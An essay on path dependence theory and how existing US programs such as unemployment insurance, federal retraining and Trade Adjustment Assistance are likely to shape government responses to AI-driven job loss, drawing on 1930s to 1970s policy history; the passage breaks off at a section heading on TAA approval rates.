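# How existing institutions are likely to shape government responses to AI job loss

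## What path dependence means and which programs already exist

AI displacement is the loss of jobs or hiring because artificial intelligence does the work. To respond, a government needs an agency to run the response, money to pay for it and rules about who gets help. It can create these, or it can adapt an existing program, meaning a benefit, tax or service that is already in law and has staff, records and payment systems when the displacement begins. Path dependence is a process in which earlier choices make switching harder, so later choices tend to follow them. Theorists of path dependence would therefore expect governments mostly to adapt existing programs. If the theorists are right, the United States will adapt its unemployment insurance, retraining grants and tax credits long before it creates a national income guarantee, and other countries will adapt the programs they already have.

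This is a prediction about what governments will do, whether or not it would be wise. A few extra months of benefits could help an office worker who needs time to find a similar job, but would do much less for someone whose occupation has disappeared.

The evidence of AI displacement in late 2026 consists mainly of weak hiring. In November the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the US economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would imply. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) compares the actual total of about 31.9 million with the roughly 33.4 million expected if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The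 researchers think the gap comes from weak hiring, with few layoffs. They also caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it, so AI's share of the 1.5 million is unknown. RAISE US has some stake in the subject, since two dozen companies and philanthropies back it and its purpose is to help workers train for an AI economy (Rockefeller Foundation, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*, 2026).

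Studies of narrower groups have mixed results. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the new college graduates most exposed to AI, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no detectable effect on employment in those where workers use AI heavily, though real wage growth in them fell by 6.7% after 2023. These findings may both be true, because when employers stop hiring junior workers, an occupation's total headcount barely changes for the first year or two, and the occupational data stop in 2025.

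### Increasing returns

The theory of path dependence began with technologies. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, asked what happens when the payoff from choosing something rises with the number of people who have already chosen it. Economists call this increasing returns. Arthur's simplest illustration is an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference between the left and right sides of the road. At first they drive on both. Once one side gets ahead by chance, the benefit of joining it grows quickly, and soon everyone drives on that side.

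In Arthur's formal model, two kinds of buyer choose between technologies A and B. Suppose the first kind starts with a payoff of 10 from A and 6 from B, the second kind has the reverse, and each sale of a technology adds 1 to its payoff for all later buyers. Buyers at first choose their own favorite. But if A gets five sales ahead, its lead adds 5 to its relative payoff, which outweighs the second kind's initial preference of 4 for B, so every later buyer chooses A. If each buyer is equally likely to be either kind, chance determines which technology locks in, and this happens after 25 buyers on average.

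Arthur identified four properties of such a process. The winning technology may not be the better one. Once it has won, a small subsidy to its rival does not change the outcome. An observer who knew every buyer's preferences, but not the order in which they arrived, could not have predicted the winner. Finally, early accidents do not average out the way they would in an ordinary market, because each one changes later choices.

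The best-known example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the typebars from jamming, and Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 of these machines. Rivals soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam, with a keyboard whose home row held ten letters that could spell more than 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which teachers developed on the Remington layout from the late 1880s. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it, and the whole system became cheaper to use as it spread.

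In David's account, manufacturers could rearrange keys at little cost, but typists could not easily relearn them, so the machines changed to fit the people. Public programs have a similar asymmetry. A legislature can rewrite a benefit formula in an afternoon, but an agency may need months or years to change its software, records and staff training, so legislatures tend to choose formulas that the agency can already administer.

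A Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, shows the arithmetic of path dependence. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it, and adds another of the same color. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of red rises to 2/3. A second red makes it 3/4. Three reds in a row therefore have a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, twice the probability of three heads from a fair coin. A red first draw raises the red share by 17 percentage points, from 50% to 67%. By the hundredth draw, the urn holds 101 balls, and adding one more changes the share by less than a percentage point. The red share settles down over time, but it is equally likely to settle at any value from 0% to 100%.

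In that version both colors survive. David had in mind a stronger version, in which the leading color's advantage grows faster than its share and one color ends up with practically the whole urn. For example, if the odds follow the square of the number of balls, the chance of drawing red again is 4/5 after one red draw, 9/10 after two and 16/17 after three. After just the first red draw, the probability that black is never drawn is already about 54%.

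Social programs look more like the milder urn. Several of them coexist for decades, and an early start gives a program a large share of the money and staff without driving out the rest. The urn also shows how a process that is unpredictable at first can become more predictable later. Nobody could have forecast the mix from the first few draws, but AI displacement comes after these programs have developed for decades, when one more shock is unlikely to change their shares much.

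### Why politics is more prone to it than markets

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, by the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), applied the argument to governments. Pierson used "path dependence" narrowly, to mean only cases where each step makes the next step in the same direction more likely because leaving the path has become harder. Pierson thought the looser claim that past events influence later ones was true but not very helpful.

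Arthur listed four conditions that produce increasing returns, and a benefit for displaced workers meets all of them. The first is high set-up costs, because a government has to define eligibility, find a way to check claims, arrange appeals and connect a payment system before it can pay anyone. The second is learning, since claims examiners and payroll departments know the old rules and make fewer mistakes with them. The third is coordination. Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is worth more when more connecting lines use it, and a benefit agency that relies on employers' wage reports is in much the same position. The fourth is expectations, because lobbyists and legislators put their effort into the bill they think others will support, which is often an extension of an earlier law.

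Markets have these features too, but competition gives people alternatives. A worker with a bad boss can look for another job, and an inventor with a better product can find investors and sell it. Nobody can take their payroll taxes to a competing unemployment agency, and no competitor can drive a badly run one into bankruptcy. Politics also has no equivalent of prices to show that a program is failing. Even when the failure is obvious, it is hard to tell which part of a large system caused it. People in authority can also rewrite the rules in their own favor, so that a small advantage grows over time.

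Pierson added two reasons why switching is especially hard. The first is that elected officials have short horizons, and the costs of replacing a program come immediately while most of the benefits arrive after the next election. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to work on Social Security's long-term deficit because it was "some other guy's problem" in 2010. The second is the number of veto points, the stages at which somebody can block a change. A federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress, get the president's signature and survive the courts, and a program that the states run also needs their cooperation. Some of these veto points are deliberate, because the people who design a program often want to protect it from their successors.

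Pierson acknowledged a counterpoint in a footnote. A government can order everyone to switch at once, as the British government did with the metric system, which a market could not easily do. Pierson considered this a modest example, since changing units is inexpensive and the main difficulty is getting everyone to do it together. But some responses to AI displacement may be more like switching to the metric system than overhauling unemployment insurance. For example, a flat cash payment to every adult requires very few judgments about who qualifies.

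### How programs change without being replaced

Path-dependent programs can still change, and political scientists such as Kathleen Thelen and Jacob Hacker distinguish several kinds of gradual change. Layering adds new rules or benefits to an existing program without replacing it. In 1970, for example, Congress supplemented ordinary unemployment insurance with Extended Benefits, which provide extra weeks of payment when unemployment is high. Drift occurs when a program's rules stay fixed while the world changes, so the program's effects change. The federal unemployment tax, for example, has applied only to the first $7,000 of a worker's annual wages since 1983, a shrinking part of most people's pay. Conversion uses an existing program for a new purpose. Congress funded public employment offices in 1933 to match workers with vacancies, and within a few years states were also using them to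 check that people on benefits were looking for work.

A critical juncture is a short period in which constraints loosen and a choice has lasting effects, such as the months in 1934 and 1935 when the Roosevelt administration designed Social Security. Pierson warns against equating critical junctures with path dependence, because a small event at the right moment can also set a path. Policy feedback is the effect of a policy on later politics, which may strengthen or weaken support for the policy. Social Security, for example, gave older Americans a pension that they have since voted to protect.

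### The tax offset of 1935

Unemployment insurance (UI) pays temporary benefits to people who lose their jobs. In the United States, the states run it under federal rules because of a tax provision that Congress adopted ninety years ago.

At the start of 1935, only Wisconsin had an unemployment insurance (UI) law. Other legislatures had considered bills and dropped them, partly because they feared employers would move to states without a UI tax. President Roosevelt's Committee on Economic Security, led by Labor Secretary Frances Perkins, had to choose between a national program and a partnership with the states. Perkins recalled in a memoir that the committee agreed on a national program, then heard doubts that Congress would pass it, met again and went back to a federal-state plan. This looks like a strong example of the early stage of path dependence, when small events can determine which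 path is taken.

The Social Security Act of 1935 addressed the states' fear by imposing a federal payroll tax on employers with eight or more workers and letting them subtract what they paid into an approved state unemployment fund, up to 90% of the tax. The federal tax reached 3% in 1938. At that rate, a firm with a $100,000 payroll in a state with no UI law owed the US Treasury $3,000, and the state's unemployed got nothing for it. In a state with an approved law and a 2.7% tax, the same firm still paid $3,000, but $2,700 went to the state fund and $300 to the Treasury. A state would therefore save its employers no money by refusing to take part. By the summer of 1937 every state had a law.

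The tax credit used to set up unemployment insurance also had a precedent. The federal estate tax already gave credit for state inheritance taxes, and the Supreme Court had upheld that arrangement in 1927. The drafters worried that the Court would reject their law, so they chose a form it had already accepted. In 1937 the Court upheld the unemployment insurance credit too, by five votes to four.

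The offset still determines who pays. The federal tax is now 6% on the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages, but employers in states that comply get a 5.4% credit, which leaves $42 a year per worker. States fund regular benefits through their own taxes, nearly all from employers. Only Alaska, New Jersey and Pennsylvania also tax workers. Federal law lets an employer claim the full credit while paying a lower state rate, provided that rate reflects its workers' record of unemployment. Every state therefore adopted experience rating, under which a firm's tax goes up when its former workers draw benefits. This has given employers a reason to contest claims and resist more generous rules, an example of negative policy feedback. The tax is also poorly suited to AI displacement. A firm that replaces staff with software may pay a higher rate for a few years, but on a smaller payroll, and a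 firm that stops hiring pays less from the start.

The same design determines who qualifies. Each state sets its own test within federal limits, but every state requires enough wages from covered work during a base period, usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. Claimants must also have lost the job through no fault of their own, and be able to work, available for work and looking for it. The 1935 act left out farm and domestic workers, and Congress did not extend coverage to many of them until the 1970s. Self-employed people generally remain excluded because no employer pays tax on their earnings, and people who have never had a job are excluded too. If the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US are right that AI's effect appears as hiring that never happens, many of the people it affects first have no wage record and cannot collect benefits from the main American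 program for job loss.

Each of the 53 unemployment insurance programs, which include those of the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, also runs its own computer system for wage records and claims. When Congress changes a benefit, all 53 agencies have to carry out the change. Federal grants cover most of the agencies' running costs, so a state that wants better software usually waits for federal money, but the federal government owns none of the systems it pays for.

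In the 1940s Senator Robert Wagner and his allies introduced bills to replace the state UI programs with a national one, but none passed. By then the states had their own officials, trust funds and tax schedules, and employers in low-tax states had an advantage to protect. These made the state programs harder to replace, as Pierson describes. But some of the resistance came from a general preference for state government that predates UI, so the bills' failure is consistent with path dependence but doesn't establish it as the cause.

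### Other programs a response could use

UI is the obvious program to adapt, but not the only one. The table lists the main American programs that already pay or train adults who are out of work or poorly paid.

| Program | First law | Who runs it | What a person has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | 1935 | States, under federal rules | Recent covered wages and a job lost through no fault of their own |
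| Job centers and training grants | 1933 for job offices; current law 2014 | States and local boards, mostly with federal money | Varies by service; funds for training are limited |
| Social Security retirement pensions | 1935 | Social Security Administration | Age 62 or over and, usually, ten years of covered work |
| Social Security Disability Insurance | 1956 | Social Security Administration; state agencies judge the medical evidence | Enough past work and a condition that prevents substantial work |
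| Food assistance (SNAP) | 1964 | States, mostly with federal money | Low household income; many adults must also work or train |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | 1975 | Internal Revenue Service | Earnings during the year, below a ceiling |

Most of these programs require a record of work. The tax credit requires earnings in the same year, so it can supplement the wages of a displaced worker who takes a lower-paid job but gives nothing to one who finds no job. None of the programs bases eligibility on whether automation caused the job loss. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the 1962 program for workers who lost jobs to imports, did base eligibility on the cause of a layoff, but it has been closed to new applicants since 2022.

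Other rich countries have different programs, so comparing their responses to the same shock can test the prediction. The responses should be similar if governments choose whatever best fits the problem, but if governments follow their existing programs, the responses should differ in the ways those programs already did.

### The objection, and what would count against the prediction

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis made a forceful case against the theory in their 1995 paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They distinguished three claims that its supporters often confuse. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second degree, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known it would. In the third degree, people choose or stay on a worse path even though a better one was known and feasible. Liebowitz and Margolis accept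 that the first two are common but deny that anyone has documented the third in a market. It makes sense for a firm to keep using machinery it has already paid for as long as running it costs less than buying and running something new. By the same reasoning, a government that reuses its unemployment insurance system may simply be saving money.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that lock-in to a worse path creates an opportunity for profit. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, although B yields more once enough people have adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis recast the two technologies as sites for a town, each with a single landowner. If 100 firms will eventually come, the owner of site B could spend up to 2,090 to attract them, while the owner of site A could spend up to 1,450. The owner of B can therefore outbid the owner of A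 and pay early arrivals to accept lower returns at first. Their historical example is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for two years, but by the middle of 1979 VHS, which could record for longer, was outselling it by more than two to one.

Pierson answers that this remedy depends on ownership. A landowner collects higher rents when the town succeeds, but nobody can patent a better unemployment system and profit from it. That seems right, and it limits the objection's force in politics. It does not show that existing programs are inefficient, but the prediction does not require them to be. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, a later reply to the two critics, David argues that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. Governments may reuse old programs because doing so is cheap and quick, which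 can be an excellent reason in an emergency. Any harm would fall on the people the old program fails to reach.

A second, stronger complaint is that path dependence can explain anything if it means only that history matters. Almost every new program resembles some older one, so a determined scholar will find a precedent for it. The prediction that existing institutions will shape responses to AI job loss is worth testing only if some result would count against it.

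The clearest evidence against the prediction would be a new program that outlives the emergency that prompted it and has its own eligibility rules, funding and means of delivery. Any new benefit will rely on existing institutions for something, if only the Treasury's payment services, so that reliance should count only where it affects who gets paid, how much or how soon. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, has proposed a response that might qualify. Irwin and Brown report that he would spend revenue from AI-driven productivity gains on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services. If Congress set up a new agency to hire people for that work, funded it with a new tax and kept it going for years, the prediction would have failed in an important case. If Congress sent the same money through the existing job centers as another grant, the prediction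 would have held.

By this standard the prediction has failed before. UI had no federal predecessor in 1935. The drafters borrowed the form of its tax credit, but the benefit, the payroll tax and most of the state agencies were new, and they have lasted. So the claim can only be that governments mostly adapt existing programs, and that exceptions require a shock on the scale of the Depression. That qualification could make the claim impossible to disprove if any inconvenient case could be called a critical juncture after the fact. The conditions for one therefore have to be visible beforehand, for example very high unemployment, a large change in who holds power, or the collapse of existing programs. Severe AI displacement could bring about all of these, so the theory is a more reliable guide to a moderate shock than to an extreme one.

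We can check this against past shocks if we ask the same four questions about each one. What programs existed before the shock? Which of them, if any, did the government build its response on? Whom did the response miss? What remained after the emergency ended?

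## How the automation scare of the 1960s produced today's retraining system

In the 1950s, American unemployment stopped returning to its old level after recessions, and many people blamed automation. The rate rose from 3.9% in 1947 to 5.7% in 1960, according to Kremen's *MDTA*, a Labor Department history of the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962. Over the same years, the share of unemployed people who had been out of work for 27 weeks or more rose from 7% to 11%. Union leaders pointed to the railroads, which carried as much freight in 1960 as in 1957 with 10% fewer workers. Walter Buckingham, who ran a school of industrial management, told Congress that the displaced worker "is not fired. He is the one who is not hired." The Burning Glass Institute suspects that AI is having a similar effect on hiring today.

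Economists disagreed about the cause of unemployment. Some thought jobs had changed faster than workers' skills and wanted retraining. Others thought total spending in the economy was too low and wanted tax cuts or public investment. Congress tried retraining in 1962 and a large tax cut in 1964.

### Who would run the training

The federal government already had several programs it could use, but none retrained experienced workers on a large scale. The states ran unemployment insurance and the public employment offices, and since the Smith-Hughes Act of 1917 they had received federal grants for vocational education. The Labor Department had a small apprenticeship bureau, which advised employers and unions but taught no courses. Most states stopped paying unemployment benefits to people who enrolled in a course, because they were no longer considered available for work.

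The first retraining bill came from inside the vocational school system. William Cooper, a supervisor in Pennsylvania's vocational education program, suggested a national version of that state's retraining scheme to Senator Joseph Clark. Cooper then drafted the bill at the Washington headquarters of the American Vocational Association, the schools' lobby. It used the Smith-Hughes formula and gave the money to state education agencies. Michael March, an analyst at the federal Bureau of the Budget, thought those agencies were outdated and wanted the Labor Department to pay the whole cost and buy training from any school, union or company that could provide it. President Kennedy sent Congress a bill along the lines of March's proposal in May 1961.

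The association responded with 34 amendments, and a Senate subcommittee accepted 20 of them. State vocational boards regained control of classroom training, and the states had to pay half the cost after two years. The Labor Department still chose the trainees and the occupations. It also kept on-the-job training, which it assigned to the apprenticeship bureau to reassure the building unions. Kennedy signed the law on March 15, 1962. The association's president had argued, correctly, that educators already had the staff and buildings, but the association also wanted to protect its members' authority. Both motives favored the existing program, so we can't tell from this episode which mattered more.

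Under the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, state agencies paid trainees an allowance for up to 52 weeks, normally no more than the average weekly unemployment insurance benefit in their state. To qualify, an unemployed person needed three years of work experience and had to be the head of a family or household. People aged 19 to 21 could get at most $20 a week, and their allowances could not exceed 5% of the total. Most married women and nearly everyone new to the labor market could therefore train only if someone else covered their living costs.

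The federal retraining program of the 1960s was mostly an adaptation of existing institutions, though it is a close case. State vocational boards taught the classes, state employment offices helped select the trainees, and the unemployment insurance benefit determined how much trainees had to live on. But the program had its own budget and eligibility rules, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Job Training Takes Hold* calls it the first major federal job training program.

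### The automation commission

In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because IBM sold them.

The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), found that output per hour worked had grown by 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2% a year from then until 1965. Because the labor force was also growing by about 1.9% a year, the economy had to grow by about 5% a year to keep unemployment from rising if working hours stayed the same. The commission concluded that slow growth in demand had caused the high unemployment of the 1950s. In its view, technology affected which workers lost their jobs, while overall growth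 determined how many people were unemployed and for how long.

The commission's first recommendation was therefore to keep total spending high. For people who still could not find work, it proposed that the government become the employer of last resort, starting with about $2 billion for 500,000 full-time jobs. State and local governments and nonprofits would do most of the hiring. The commission estimated that hospitals, schools, parks and similar services could use 5.3 million relatively low-skilled workers.

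The commission proposed an income floor for families without adequate earnings and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the Treasury pays people whose income is below a set level. In one version, a family would receive 14% of its unused tax exemptions and deductions. A family with $3,700 of these and an income of $500 would have $3,200 unused and receive $448 a year. The commission estimated that this version would cost $2 billion a year, while more generous plans would have cost over $20 billion.

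The commission also wanted better unemployment insurance. US benefits averaged about 35% of a worker's former wage, compared with more than 50% in most of the European countries its researcher had studied.

| Proposal in 1966 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Public service jobs | Congress funded them on a large scale in the 1970s and ended them in the early 1980s |
| Income floor | The House passed a version twice, but the Senate did not; a tax credit for workers followed in 1975 |
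| Higher and longer UI benefits under federal standards | Congress added Extended Benefits in 1970 but set no national minimum benefit |
| Federal takeover of state employment offices | Congress did not adopt it, and the states still run the offices |
| National computerized job matching | The Labor Department ran a national online job bank from 1995 to 2007 |
| Permanent relocation aid | It never became a separate national program, though local boards may help with moving costs |
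| Two free years of education after high school | Congress created grants for low-income students in 1972 but no national entitlement |

Unemployment was about 5% when Congress created the commission and 3.8% when it reported, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). The chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in an introduction to the report that recent events had not changed the commission's basic recommendations. But with unemployment lower, Congress had less reason to act on them. The proposals to take power from the states did worst. The public service jobs program was an exception for a while, growing larger than the commission had initially requested. CLASP's *Workforce Timeline* (2009) records an expansion from 310,000 jobs to 725,000 for fiscal 1978. But the program did not last, so it is not an example of a new program that outlived its emergency.

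### How the income floor became a wage supplement

In August 1969, President Nixon proposed an income floor called the Family Assistance Plan, which would have paid $1,600 a year to a family of four with no other income. The family's first $720 of earnings would not reduce the benefit. Each dollar after that would reduce it by 50 cents, so payments would stop at earnings of $3,920. The plan covered families with children, including families with a working father, which existing welfare programs mostly left out.

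The House passed Nixon's Family Assistance Plan in April 1970 by 243 votes to 155, but the Senate Finance Committee rejected it that November. Conservatives on the committee objected to adding millions of working families to the welfare rolls and thought the plan would discourage work. The National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented welfare recipients, opposed it because it considered $1,600 too little. The House passed a revised version in 1971. In 1972 Congress dropped the part for families and kept a national minimum income for elderly, blind or disabled people, which became Supplemental Security Income. A single Senate committee had stopped the larger reform, as one would expect from Pierson's argument about veto points.

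Russell Long, the committee's chairman, preferred a bonus for low-paid workers, and in 1975 Congress enacted a version of it as the Earned Income Tax Credit. The credit paid parents 10% of their first $4,000 of earnings, so a family with no earnings got nothing and one earning $4,000 got $400. It fell to zero at an income of $8,000. Ignoring inflation since Nixon's proposal, his plan would have paid a family of four $1,600 if it had no earnings and nothing if it earned $4,000. Congress followed the commission's suggestion to use income tax returns to decide who qualified, but it gave the largest payments to working parents rather than to families with no earnings.

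### From displaced workers to disadvantaged ones

The retraining program changed its purpose within a few years, a case of conversion. It first focused on experienced workers who had lost jobs to automation, but as unemployment fell among white men, it gave more attention to the needs of minorities, young people and the poor, according to the Congressional Research Service (1983). Labor Department researchers had also noticed in the program's first year that many applicants had little schooling. In December 1963 Congress amended the act to add special programs for youth (*Public Law 88-214*), and the War on Poverty began the next year.

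Congress has replaced the federal job training law four times since 1962. The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 gave state and local governments more control over the money and paid for public service jobs. The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 ended those jobs, gave local business leaders a larger role and set up a separate program for laid-off workers. The Workforce Investment Act (WIA) of 1998 brought services together in job centers and gave trainees vouchers for courses. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014 kept the centers and most of the services. Some recent proposals would use WIOA to respond to AI displacement.

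The retraining system continued after the fear of automation that produced it had faded, as path dependence predicts. It may have survived because schools, local officials and contractors defended it, but it also came to serve poor workers, who may have needed training more than the skilled workers of 1962 did.

Today's system is in some ways broader than UI. Its Dislocated Worker program accepts self-employed people who have lost their work because of general economic conditions, and its Adult program is open to anyone aged 18 or over, so a graduate who has never had a job can apply. But the Adult program gives priority to people on public assistance and others with low incomes, and funding is limited. Mathematica, a research company, reported that under WIA the two programs served about 7 million job seekers for about $1.8 billion, or roughly $260 each. At that average, the programs could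 pay for some help from an adviser, but very few people could get a long course.

### How well retraining works

The best evidence on the general programs comes from a randomized trial reported in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018). Mathematica and its partners chose 28 local areas at random and enrolled more than 34,000 job seekers between November 2011 and April 2013. One group could get every service, including WIA-funded training. A second could get one-on-one help from staff but no WIA-funded training for 15 months, and a third could use only basic services such as job listings.

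Offering people help from staff raised their earnings. Over 30 months, they earned about $7,100, or 20%, more than people with basic services, according to surveys. The gain was about $3,300, or 7%, over 36 months, according to government wage records. Adding the offer of training produced no detectable increase in earnings or employment. Only 41% of the people in the full-service group who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it.

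But the trial was a weak test of training itself. Many people without access to WIA money paid for courses themselves or found other funding, so 41% of the staff-help group took training, compared with 50% of the full-service group. Wilson (2019), writing for the National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for training, argued that the study therefore does not show whether vocational training works. That is fair, but the result is still discouraging for a legislator deciding whether to expand the program, because the offer of funding raised enrollment by only nine percentage points.

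Some smaller programs have done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomized trials of programs that prepare low-wage workers for jobs in a particular industry. Participants' earnings rose by 12% to 34%, mainly because they moved into better-paid industries and occupations. These programs screen applicants first, teach both technical and workplace skills, and provide support during the course. The trial of one such program, WorkAdvance, enrolled 2,564 people across four providers (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2019). The screening makes it hard to know whether the gains would hold for everyone who uses a job center, and each industry can hire only so many trainees.

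*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of retraining for workers in jobs that AI might do. It matched workers in about 108,000 periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2023 with similar job seekers who had received only job-search help. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common exposed occupations, one of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025). Training raised exposed workers' earnings by about $1,470 a quarter, or about 15% of what trainees in the sample typically earned before. Those who aimed for another AI-intensive occupation gained 29% less than those who trained for more general work. A revised version with data to 2024 put the gain for exposed workers at about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024, mostly because trainees moved into less exposed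 occupations.

These estimates probably overstate how much training would help workers displaced by AI. The researchers did not assign training at random, and more motivated people may have chosen it. The 2025 version also includes only people who had earnings in each of the three quarters after the program, so it leaves out trainees who failed to find steady work. Still, the results do not contradict the WIA trial. If training raised earnings by $1,000 a quarter, the trial's nine-percentage-point difference in enrollment would have raised the full-service group's average by only $90 a quarter, an effect the trial could easily have missed.

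In the 2025 version, the gains were concentrated in the years when worker shortages were greatest, which suggests that retraining would help least if AI displacement were severe. The retraining system has never faced such displacement. Recessions and a pandemic caused the unemployment peaks of 10.8% in 1982, 10% in 2009 and 14.8% in April 2020, and most kinds of work were still there when hiring recovered. The 1966 commission described job seekers as a queue and warned that, when jobs are scarce, training people at the back only moves them ahead of others. The studies above could miss this problem, because they count a trainee's new job as a success even if another applicant would otherwise have had it.

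## Trade Adjustment Assistance, 1962 to 2022

A few months after the retraining act of 1962, Congress created a separate program, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), for people who lost their jobs to imports. TAA offered them more money and longer training than other unemployed people could get, but only if a federal agency agreed that imports had caused the layoff. Members of Congress, academics and AI companies have suggested it as a model for helping workers displaced by AI, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), an Equitable Growth history by former White House budget official Jacob Leibenluft.

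### The bargain with the unions

The idea began with David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, who in 1954 proposed aid for workers who lost jobs to trade. He sat on President Eisenhower's commission on foreign economic policy, which rejected the proposal by 16 votes to 1. John F. Kennedy, then a first-term senator, introduced a similar plan as a bill. As president, he wanted authority to negotiate large tariff cuts, and in 1962 he included the plan in his trade bill.

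Kennedy argued that lower tariffs help the country as a whole but cost some people their jobs, and that the government owes those people help because it chose the policy. Hornbeck's *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy* (2013) gives the same justification for the program. The program also won votes. George Meany, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, told the Senate that it was "indispensable to our support of the trade program as a whole." *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1987), by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of Congress, recounts these early years.

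The benefits were generous for their time. A weekly allowance, together with unemployment insurance, could replace up to 75% of a worker's former wage for a year, while ordinary unemployment benefits averaged about 35%. Workers in training could collect it for another 26 weeks, and the training was free. The program also paid moving expenses for workers who found a job elsewhere.

TAA supplemented unemployment insurance. It had its own eligibility test and federal money, but existing state agencies delivered it. Unemployment insurance offices paid the allowances, and employment offices were supposed to help people find jobs or courses. The program's later history depended a good deal on how well those offices did the extra work.

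### What workers had to prove

Under the 1962 law, a group of workers, their union or their employer had to petition the Tariff Commission, a federal agency that investigated imports. The commission had to find that the United States had lowered a tariff in a trade agreement, that imports had risen mainly because of the lower tariff, and that those imports were the major cause of the job losses.

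"Major cause" was a very high standard. Trade law required a major cause to outweigh all other causes combined, as Nixon (1973) explained in *Special Message to the Congress Proposing Trade Reform Legislation*. Suppose imports accounted for 40% of a factory's lost sales, a recession for 35% and a domestic competitor for 25%. The workers would fail the test, even though imports were the largest single cause.

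From 1962 until November 1969, workers filed 26 petitions and the commission approved none. It then interpreted the same law more loosely and began to approve some petitions, but by early 1975 it had certified only about 54,000 workers.

By then the unions had turned against the program. The country had run merchandise trade deficits in 1971 and 1972, its first in decades, and TAA had helped almost nobody. In 1973 Meany called it "burial insurance", meaning a small payment to workers after trade had destroyed their jobs. Unions increasingly wanted limits on imports to protect the jobs themselves.

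### Nixon's plan for all unemployed workers

President Nixon drew a different conclusion from the program's failure, telling Congress in April 1973 that all displaced workers deserved adequate help, whatever the cause of their unemployment. He planned to set federal minimum standards for state unemployment insurance benefits. Until the standards took effect, workers who had lost jobs to imports would receive benefits at the new level, with an easier test of whether imports had caused the loss. After that, trade-affected workers would no longer need a special cash benefit, but they would still receive training, job-search and relocation aid.

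Under Nixon's plan, officials would not have had to investigate why someone had lost a job before deciding how much to pay them. The plan would also have overridden the states' control of benefit levels, which they had kept despite Senator Wagner's bills in the 1940s and the automation commission's proposal in 1966. Congress never set the plan's minimum standards, so the states kept that control. But in the Trade Act of 1974, Congress loosened the test for trade-affected workers and raised their benefits. Nixon had meant this part of his plan as a stopgap, but it lasted for decades.

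The new law no longer required any link to a tariff cut. Imports only needed to have "contributed importantly" to the layoffs and to a fall in the firm's sales or production. The 40% share in the example above would probably have been enough. The allowance rose to 70% of the worker's former wage, capped at the average manufacturing wage. The Labor Department took over the decisions and had 60 days to make each one.

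### From petition to payment

Brookings' *Displaced workers need more than what economists are suggesting* describes the later procedure in five steps. First, an employer, a union, a state or local workforce agency, or three or more workers filed a petition. The Labor Department then investigated whether the layoff met the legal test. If it did, a state official had to get a list of the affected employees from the employer, which was often difficult. The state unemployment insurance agency wrote to the people on the list. Finally, each worker had to report to a job center by a deadline to find out whether they personally qualified.

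In the late 1970s, the process took so long that the aid mostly arrived too late. Workers and unions typically needed seven months to file, because many had never heard of the program. The Labor Department often took another five or six months to decide, and the states two or three more to notify people and process their claims. The first payment therefore came 14 to 16 months after a typical worker lost their job. Two studies found that between 50% and 71% of recipients were back at work by the time their first payment arrived. About two-thirds eventually returned to their old jobs, so the allowance often went to people who had been on a temporary layoff.

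Very little of the money helped anyone change occupation. Of the $3.9 billion that TAA spent from 1975 to 1981, only $43 million went to training, relocation and distant job searches. About 48,000 people, or 4% of those certified, entered training. Congress had ordered a tariff-financed trust fund to pay for TAA, but the White House's Office of Management and Budget refused to set it up because the government already had a training program under the 1973 act. That program mainly served disadvantaged workers and had little money for anyone else. Its existence thus left TAA with less money for training, and in 1980 and 1981 more than 80% of TAA trainees paid their own tuition.

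### How the approval rate fell from 81% to 12%

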